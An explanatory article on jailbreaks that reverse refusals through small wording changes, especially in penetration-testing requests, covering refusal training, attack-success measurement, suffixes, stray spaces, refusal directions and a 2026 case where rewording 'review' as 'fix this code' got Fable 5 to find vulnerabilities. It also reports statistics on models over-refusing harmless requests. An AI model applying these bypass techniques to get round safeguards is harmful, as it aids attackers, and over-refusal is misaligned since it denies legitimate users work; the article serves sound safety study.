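# Jailbreaks by small prompt changes in penetration-testing requests

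## Refusals, jailbreaks and authorised hacking

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. Developers give large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, extra training so that they decline harmful requests. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but others add or change only a few words, after which a model that has just declined a task carries it out. These small changes often appear in computer security requests, because people who defend computers spend much of their time looking for weak points and testing them, as attackers do. A professional with a contract and a thief can send identical requests for help with this work.

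### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a vast quantity of writing to predict what comes next, and nothing in that stage teaches it to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in later training, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual sequence in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The developer first trains the model to imitate example answers. People then compare answers and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant, an AI system compares the answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution and also has crowd workers choose between answers, according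 to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Models can learn to refuse harmful requests from surprisingly few training examples that pair such a request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that making refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small open models with no previous chat training, each on 1,024 ordinary questions with answers and 256 unsafe requests with refusals. One of these models, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, but it also refused a harmless request to explain how to blow up a balloon.

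Training of this kind sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works badly in biology and computer security, where a general answer to a question may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. Their employer, OpenAI, changed the method for GPT-5. Two reward models now score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer that fully complies with a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A refusal that points to a safe alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5, so training favours it. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left them about as safe as before when it was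 plainly malicious.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is trying to get round the AI's restrictions. NIST classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks". In a prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's author has hidden an instruction to forward the user's email. The user is then the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, compares the trick to phishing. Usage varies, and NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when a user's text overrides the instructions of whoever built the application, and calls the third-party kind "indirect".

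OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. This gives some protection against malicious instructions in a third party's web page, but a jailbreak comes from the user, so the model can't recognise it by its source.

### What makes a break-in lawful

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Testers use much the same tools and techniques as criminals. The owner's permission is what makes their work legal, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access.

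That permission has limits, which the parties normally write down before work starts. The scope lists the systems the testers may attack, and the rules of engagement govern how they may do it. A hospital might hire a firm to test its appointments website but exclude the machines on the wards, allow work only at night, forbid anything that could knock the site offline, and require the testers to stop and call if they find patient records. A tester who moves from the website to a ward machine is acting without permission, even with good intentions.

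Capture-the-flag exercises avoid the problem by giving players deliberately weak systems to attack. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside each system, and players prove they broke in by producing it. Students learn to hack this way, and researchers commonly use the same exercises to measure how well AI models can hack.

The contract, the list of systems and the telephone number all exist outside the conversation, so a model cannot reliably check what a user describes or pastes in. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, treat this as the central difficulty, because a model that refuses all tests on live systems is useless to professionals, while one that complies without checking is useful to criminals.

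A site's administrator might send a harmless request such as "Check whether this login page locks an account after ten wrong passwords" to confirm that the lock works. Someone trying to guess his way into other people's accounts might send the same request, hoping that it doesn't. A competent answer would help both equally, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the wording which of them sent it. Knowledge like this is called dual-use, and most of computer security is dual-use to some degree.

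### Two ways to be wrong

A model that has to answer such requests can therefore fail in either direction.

| Who is asking | The model helps | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A tester with the owner's permission | Correct | Error: a wrongful refusal, and the weakness may stay open |
| An attacker | Error: the attacker gets help | Correct |

Developers reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and sometimes say so openly. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguard classifiers on Fable 5.1 (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers) will keep blocking some harmless security work in exchange for a wider safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports that on security-related coding tests it refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Whether that is progress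 depends on how many requests of each kind arrive and how much harm each error does. A test with only malicious requests would show a clear improvement, and a test with only legitimate requests would show a clear decline.

Most jailbreak tests send only harmful requests and count refusals, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, all disguised by swapping letters for look-alike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, whereas in plain text it had refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful prompts and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would rank Llama slightly ahead of Qwen,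 even though Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones under the disguise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the standard wrapper around their disguised prompts, a passage telling the model that encoded text follows. When they put it around ordinary, undisguised prompts, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, so most of the extra refusals came from the wrapper rather than the strange characters. On Qwen, the wrapper made almost no difference. They also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its published stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful disguised prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%. Measuring only refusals of harmful prompts would have missed this large improvement. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters,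 far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and a second disguise gave different figures. The exact percentages therefore will not carry over, but the argument about measurement doesn't depend on them.

Counting only the top row is just as misleading, because a model that never refuses would score well. Jones and colleagues tested eight models on dummy websites that were safe to attack, and scored each by multiplying its skill by the share of tasks it did not refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 74%. The researchers attributed its lead to a general tendency not to refuse security tasks, rather than any special understanding of the situation, and considered that tendency a risk.

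Testing on harmless prompts also shows whether a model has to refuse more harmless requests in order to refuse harmful ones. Kim and Kim trained two versions of their Llama model, one on refusals that gave a stock apology followed by reasons, the other on the reasons alone. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, the first version answered 39% and the second 71%. The second version also complied with more requests on another harmful set, 6% against 2%, but this increase was much smaller than its gain on harmless questions, which harmful prompts alone would not have revealed.

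### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the model fulfils. If they send 50 harmful requests and the model fulfils 6, the rate is 12%. If they add a phrase to all 50 and the model fulfils 20, the rate is 40%, and the phrase appears to have raised it by 28 percentage points.

A reported jailbreak success rate depends on how many tries each request gets and on who decides what counts as fulfilment. Many studies send each request several times and record a success if any answer passes. If each try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which p is 1% and the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 tries, though the attack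 itself has not improved.

They also ran the experiment, sending Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% under a crude rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 50% under a stricter judge that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The gap was wider for attacks that translate the request into a little-used language, with 96% under the crude rule and 2.7% under the strict judge. On one model, more than half of the answers to these attacks only translated the request back into English.

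In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates should be ranked only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. They say that comparisons of these rates often make a mistake similar to judging two drugs by the share of patients alive after two years on one and after three years on the other.

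When a model refuses a penetration-testing request but answers after the user changes a word, the new wording may not be the reason. The original might also have worked on a second try. To show that the wording made the difference, a test has to try both versions the same number of times and use the same judge for both.

### What counts as a small change

A small prompt change adds or alters a phrase but leaves the task essentially the same. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical information about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one written in dry engineering language and refused the one that opened more bluntly.

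Several better-known ways of defeating a refusal fall outside this definition. An attacker who can retrain a model may remove its refusals altogether, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This requires control over the model's parameters, which rewording a prompt does not. Long role-play scripts, which give the model a new character and setting, replace most of the context, so nobody can trace the result to a particular phrase. Ciphers and look-alike letters alter the whole text. Some short edits are also excluded because they change the task. A user who asks how to repair a flaw instead of how to exploit it should get a different answer.

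No definition settles the boundary between a jailbreak and a correction. When a tester responds to a refusal by adding a line about her contract, she supplies a relevant fact, but an attacker who copies that line is lying.

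## Why a few words can reverse a refusal

Researchers have several explanations for why a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer, but none is complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best-known one, from 2023, a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. Several explanations can be true at once, because some concern the aims of training and others the opening words of an answer or the activity inside the model.

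### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks that later researchers still use as a starting point. One is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user may add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer cheerfully. Training penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it writes the cheerful opening, and a refusal is then very unlikely.

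The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Models learn language from an enormous variety of text but learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so they can understand some requests that their refusal training does not cover. *Jailbroken* gives examples that include text in Base64, an encoding for sending files as plain characters, and requests that replace a sensitive word with a synonym.

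Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests, 22% when an added instruction asked for an agreeable opening, and 6% when the instruction asked for a neutral greeting instead. It complied with 25% when instructions ruled out the usual language of refusal, and with none when those instructions were reversed to encourage apologies. The content of the added text mattered, as the idea of competing objectives implies. The sample is small, though, so 22% is only seven requests and 6% is two.

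The Base64 results fit the idea of a gap in coverage. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the encoded requests, while the weaker GPT-3.5 complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since new abilities can open new gaps, and that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect.

Resisting one type of jailbreak did not protect Claude v1.3 from others. It refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, and even a harmless request in the same role-play form, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against such jailbreaks. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 methods worked.

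Wei and colleagues could not inspect these commercial models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. The causes are also broad enough to explain almost any jailbreak after it has happened. They are still useful for sorting cases. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies phrases such as "for research" under competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. A penetration tester who explains why she needs an attack tool strengthens the same tendency, whether or not her explanation is true.

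### The first words of the answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training in two open models of the time had mostly changed the choice of the first few tokens. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the openings of Google's Gemma were just as uniform.

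To find out how much these openings matter, the researchers took the version of Llama 2 without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, and had it continue from the first few words of a refusal. Harmful answers fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues. Conversely, when the researchers gave the safety-tuned Llama 2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57%.

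The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues harmfully after it. If these are 0.1% and 90%, the model gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries. If a change of wording raises the probability of the opening to 30%, the probability of a harmful answer rises to 27%, even though the probability of continuing harmfully is still 90%.

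Qi and colleagues also explained why training leaves this weakness. People who write example answers do not naturally start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

To test whether shallow training explains these reversals, researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning. When an answer was started with five harmful tokens, the model then continued it harmfully 3% of the time, down from 42%. Suffixes (text added at the end of a prompt) still worked on 19% of the AdvBench requests, down from 66%, so shallow training was probably not the only reason they worked.

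Later work suggests that developers can avoid the weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with a staged one and found that the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total across three models. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal signs that its answer is harmful grow clearer as the answer gets longer. These signs appear mainly when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model therefore has information that could stop the answer, but ordinary training has not reliably taught it to use that information to stop.

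### Suffixes, stray spaces and numbered lists

If the opening of an answer matters so much, unrelated text might reverse a refusal just by changing how the answer starts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers developed suffixes, mostly gibberish to a human reader, on small open models and then added them to 388 harmful requests to commercial models. GPT-3.5 complied with 2% of the requests without a suffix, and at least one of four suffixes worked for 87% of them. By the same measure, the rate rose from 8% to 47% for GPT-4 but only from 0% to 2% for Claude 2. The researchers thought the suffixes might have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because the small models had been trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

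Even a single character could have a similar effect. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this through an error in another experiment. They added a space to the end of the template, the fixed format that chat software wraps around a user's message. On 100 AdvBench requests, harmful answers rose from 3% to 100% for the open model Vicuna-7B and from 0% to 37% for the much larger Qwen2-72B. Llama 2's rate did not change, and Llama 3's reached only 3%. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. This rule is crude, but it matched their own reading in 74 of the 80 answers they checked. Ordinary users of a chat service cannot usually edit the template, so the result is mainly evidence of how fragile the training was.

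A stray space can reverse a refusal, probably for a reason unrelated to harm. The software that divides text into tokens normally joins a space to the word after it, so a space on its own appears in training text mostly before numbers. A stray space therefore makes some models more likely to start a numbered list, which leads into an answer more naturally than into an apology. Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral did begin opening with numbers, but some other models complied without doing so, so lists are only part of the explanation. The space had no such effect on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a different single character raised its compliance rate from 0% to 28%.

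In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) derived suffixes entirely from harmless questions and answers, so that each suffix only imposed a format, such as answering point by point or in verse. The point-by-point suffix led Llama 2 to comply with 68% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The verse suffix led it to comply with none, although it reliably produced verse in response to harmless questions. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, compliance was 88% with the point-by-point suffix and 67% with the verse suffix. An ordinary format can therefore override a refusal without any harmful content in the suffix, but not every format does so in every model. More recently, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reported a related effect in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B when the model had to answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test.

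Newer and larger models seem to resist suffixes better. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* found that smaller models were still vulnerable while larger ones resisted, but the researchers had limited computing power, and an attacker with more might do better. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still includes suffixes among the attacks that get past leading models, along with persuasive rewriting and multi-turn conversations.

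### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for where a prompt's wording affects whether the model refuses. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present. They typically find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts separately, then subtracting one average from the other.

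Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. A user who can only type prompts cannot edit activations, but the finding suggests that refusal depends on a quantity that wording can raise or lower. Consistent with this, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language* (2025) found that suffixes more easily reversed refusals of prompts whose activations were already less aligned with the refusal direction.

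A single direction does not fully explain refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found regions of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some directions were independent, meaning that erasing one barely affected how strongly the other appeared. They also weakened one of these independent directions by adding suffixes to the input, which reversed 36% of refusals.

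Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly support the simple picture in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, from safety refusals to replies that a question was incomplete, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed, but strengthening almost any of them had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. But when the researchers erased the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds and still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

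Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three kinds of successful jailbreak. Role-play left the harm signal in place but weakened the refusal signal. Rewording the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code weakened both. Both signals came back strongly while the model was answering the role-play and reworded prompts, but too late to change its answer.

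The rewritten prompts activated the refusal direction before the answer began, but the model still complied. That is difficult to explain if refusal depends on a single quantity.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, also found evidence against a single mechanism. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, and trained small classifiers to predict from the models' activations which attempts would succeed. For methods included in training, the classifiers were at least 70% accurate on every model and over 80% accurate on three. They often did worse than guessing on new methods, which suggests that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. Interventions based on non-linear features (combinations that no single direction captures) also changed the models' behaviour more than those based on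 linear features.

### A small push near the threshold

A single score is still a useful simplification for seeing why the same phrase can be decisive in one request and irrelevant in another. Suppose that everything in a prompt that counts for or against refusing adds up to a score s, and that the chance of a refusal follows the logistic curve:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model refuses half the time at a score of 0, the threshold. Suppose a user adds a phrase that lowers the score by 2.

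| Request | Score before | Chance of refusal | Score after | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly malicious | 6 | 99.8% | 4 | 98.2% |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Plainly harmless | −4 | 1.8% | −6 | 0.2% |

In all three rows, the phrase divides the odds of a refusal by e², or about 7.4. But a user would probably notice its effect only on the ambiguous request, where refusal stops being the more likely outcome. If the model always picked the more likely outcome instead of choosing randomly, the phrase would change the ambiguous request from certain refusal to certain compliance and would not change the outcome of the other two.

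Security requests probably fall near the refusal threshold more often than most requests, because attackers and defenders use the same words and a developer has reasons to train the model both to help and to refuse. The two fireworks requests to OpenAI's o3, one blunt and one dry, seem to fall close to the threshold on opposite sides.

Any model that refuses some requests and answers others will treat some similar prompts differently, so some sensitivity to small changes is unavoidable. A reversal is clearly a fault only when the change adds no relevant information about the request, as with a stray space.

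### Rare failures over many tries

The added phrase raises the malicious request's chance of success on a single try from about 0.25% to about 1.8%. The chance of refusal is still 98.2%, so almost nobody would notice the effect in a single conversation, but it can make a large difference to somebody who keeps trying. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries rises from 12% to 60%.

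An attacker may get a harmful answer without changing any words in the request. Qi and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 repeatedly while varying the settings that control its randomness, and obtained harmful answers to 55% of the requests in one set and 84% in another. They attributed this to shallow training, because with enough samples the model will eventually start an answer without refusing. Their additional training cut the two figures to 11% and 1%.

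The formula can greatly exaggerate the danger if the tries are not independent. With randomness switched off, sending the same prompt again should produce the same answer. Requests also differ in how firmly a model refuses them. Suppose a model answers 10 out of 100 harmful requests half the time and always refuses the other 90. The average success rate per try is 5%, so the formula predicts that at least one of 20 tries would succeed for 64% of the requests. The actual figure would be about 10%, because more tries would not change the model's response to the 90 it always refuses.

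The 2023 suffix results show the same pattern in real data. Three of the suffix prompts worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of the requests to GPT-4. If their successes had been independent, at least one would have worked on about 65% of the requests. The actual figure was 47%, even with a fourth prompt included, so the prompts tended to succeed on the same requests.

Attempts that exploit different weaknesses should overlap less in which requests they succeed on. No single method in *Jailbroken* worked on more than 84% of the requests to Claude v1.3, but at least one of the 28 methods worked on every request. A developer who tests a model by repeating one kind of change may therefore miss much of what a persistent attacker would find by trying several kinds.

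### Ordinary wording and odd strings

The explanations differ on whether ordinary, readable wording should reverse refusals as well as strange strings do. Competing objectives most clearly predicts that it should, because on that account a phrase works through its meaning, by giving an instruction or a reason to help, and gibberish has little meaning. Mismatched generalisation mostly predicts the opposite, because refusal training covers plain English best. Readable wording could still work on this account if the training examples happened to miss it, such as an unfamiliar name for a familiar task.

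The shallow-training explanation applies equally to readable and unreadable prompt changes. Anything that changes the first few words of the answer should work, including a polite request for a numbered list. The original refusal-direction account doesn't distinguish between them either. The two signals that Chua and colleagues measured, however, suggest a separate way for readable wording to work, since rewriting a request can make it register as less harmful.

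Experiments show that readable wording can be effective. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, Base64 worked on 34% of requests, not far ahead of the plain-English instructions at 22% and 25%. The gap was wider on Claude v1.3, where Base64 worked on 38% and the instructions on 0% and 16%. Kirch and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on newer models, including some that scramble the text, and the most successful method on each of the five models was in readable English. Two of these methods were long role-play scripts, so they are not evidence about small changes. The others were an instruction about how to begin the answer, which was the most successful method on two models, and a request for an encyclopaedia article.

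The strongest hint that small changes can reverse a refusal comes from an informal test by one of the suffix researchers. Where their suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, the researcher spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and got nearly all of the remaining requests through. Often it was enough to describe the same request in milder terms. But the model is now old, and nobody checked whether resending the original wording as many times would also have worked.

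Readable wording probably works at least as well as odd strings on the open models that researchers have studied most. It may have a larger advantage on current leading models if these resist suffixes better. However, none of these experiments compares a short readable phrase with a suffix on such a model under equal conditions.

It is also harder to train a model to resist readable wording than gibberish. A developer can teach a model to disregard gibberish with little effect on honest users, who have no reason to type it. But honest penetration testers do explain their purpose, describe their work in dry technical terms and ask for numbered steps, so a model that learned to treat these habits as suspicious would refuse more of them.

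## Renaming the task and the Fable 5 case of June 2026

Many computer security tasks have more than one accurate name, and a model may refuse a task under one name but carry it out under another. In June 2026, renaming a task in this way led the US government to impose export controls on a commercial AI model. Researchers had already measured a similar effect, in which models help more often when an attacker leaves out the malicious purpose of a request.

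### Neutral and openly malicious wording

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) tested how chat models respond to the small technical questions an attacker might ask during an attack. They wrote 100 requests for help with single steps, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Each request had one version that revealed the malicious intent and another that asked for help in neutral technical language. They tested three leading models of the time, ran each test five times, and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

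| Model | Complied with malicious wording | Complied with neutral wording | Answered neutral wording correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The same models refused far more of the intrusion requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Claude complied with 8% of them, GPT-4 with 13% and Gemini with 34%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that these prompts are too obviously malicious to show how a model would respond to a real attacker, who has no reason to reveal criminal intent.

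Wording may not explain the whole gap between the two versions. The neutral requests specified operating systems, tools and programming languages, which the malicious ones left out, and in some of the neutral ones the user also posed as a system administrator. Either difference could have made the models more willing to help. The set of requests is also small, and all three models are now long out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the results preliminary. They rated this kind of misuse a moderate risk, because the answers were often wrong and mostly sped up techniques that attackers already knew.

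A model that refuses the malicious version of a request and answers the neutral one isn't necessarily making a mistake. Admitting to planning an attack is a good reason for refusal, but someone who asks the same technical question without giving a purpose may well be honest. Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought that refusing such questions would often be too aggressive. The Fable 5 case is harder to excuse this way, because neither of its two phrases mentioned a bad purpose.

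### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because an earlier Mythos model, released to selected companies in April, could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades and combine several of them into a complete attack.

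Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week. Anthropic privately showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who has given the most detailed public account of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues". It complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and the researchers then carried out several manual steps. Anthropic says the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

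*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

Accounts conflict about what happened on Friday 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an administration official who said that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

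The formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and former White House adviser, says that getting the models disabled for everyone had been the government's real goal.

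Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by the following Tuesday. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

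### A bypass or ordinary defence

Moussouris argues that the Amazon researchers hadn't bypassed anything. She says defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and need a model that can help with all three. "The prompts worked because they were defensive requests," she writes, adding that any attempt to block them would make the model worse at repairing software.

About 100 security professionals agreed with her and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). The signatories said that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in a similar way. Defenders also had much to lose from the controls. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview, the earlier Mythos model, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in a single version of Firefox.

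Kahn makes the main opposing argument, that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in somebody else's program. Moussouris argues that the benefit to defenders is much greater than the help to attackers, and that attackers will soon have other similarly capable models anyway.

Moussouris isn't a neutral witness, since Anthropic chose her to read the report and she was campaigning against the controls. Anthropic's later description matches hers on the main facts, although she doesn't describe any of the output as an exploit in her post. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cited her for the claim that the researchers had bypassed Fable's guardrails, a description she rejects in her post.

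The government's case is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Most of the reasons on record come from unnamed officials and sources. They told Axios that Amazon had shown how to reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One official said other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so the government could make sure its own systems were ready.

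*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises an account that David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave under his own name. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

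Nolan relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Without evidence, this suspicion adds little to the government's case.

Amazon said little in public. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, though one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies', were a concern. If so, the government itself decided to restrict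 only Anthropic's models. Amazon's spokesperson confirmed to the Miami Herald that the cutoff also affected the company's cloud business. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence.

Anthropic and Moussouris disagreed with officials partly because the two sides were judging different things. Anthropic and Moussouris looked at the answers the researchers had obtained, which seemed ordinary. Officials seem to have worried more about what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, and they saw even a modest bypass as a warning. Both concerns are reasonable, but assessing them requires different evidence.

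### Weaker models and the same flaws

Anthropic tested its side of the argument by giving the same work to other models. It reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tried also reproduced the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model.

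This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from the result, but the other models were publicly available, so Amazon or the government could have checked it.

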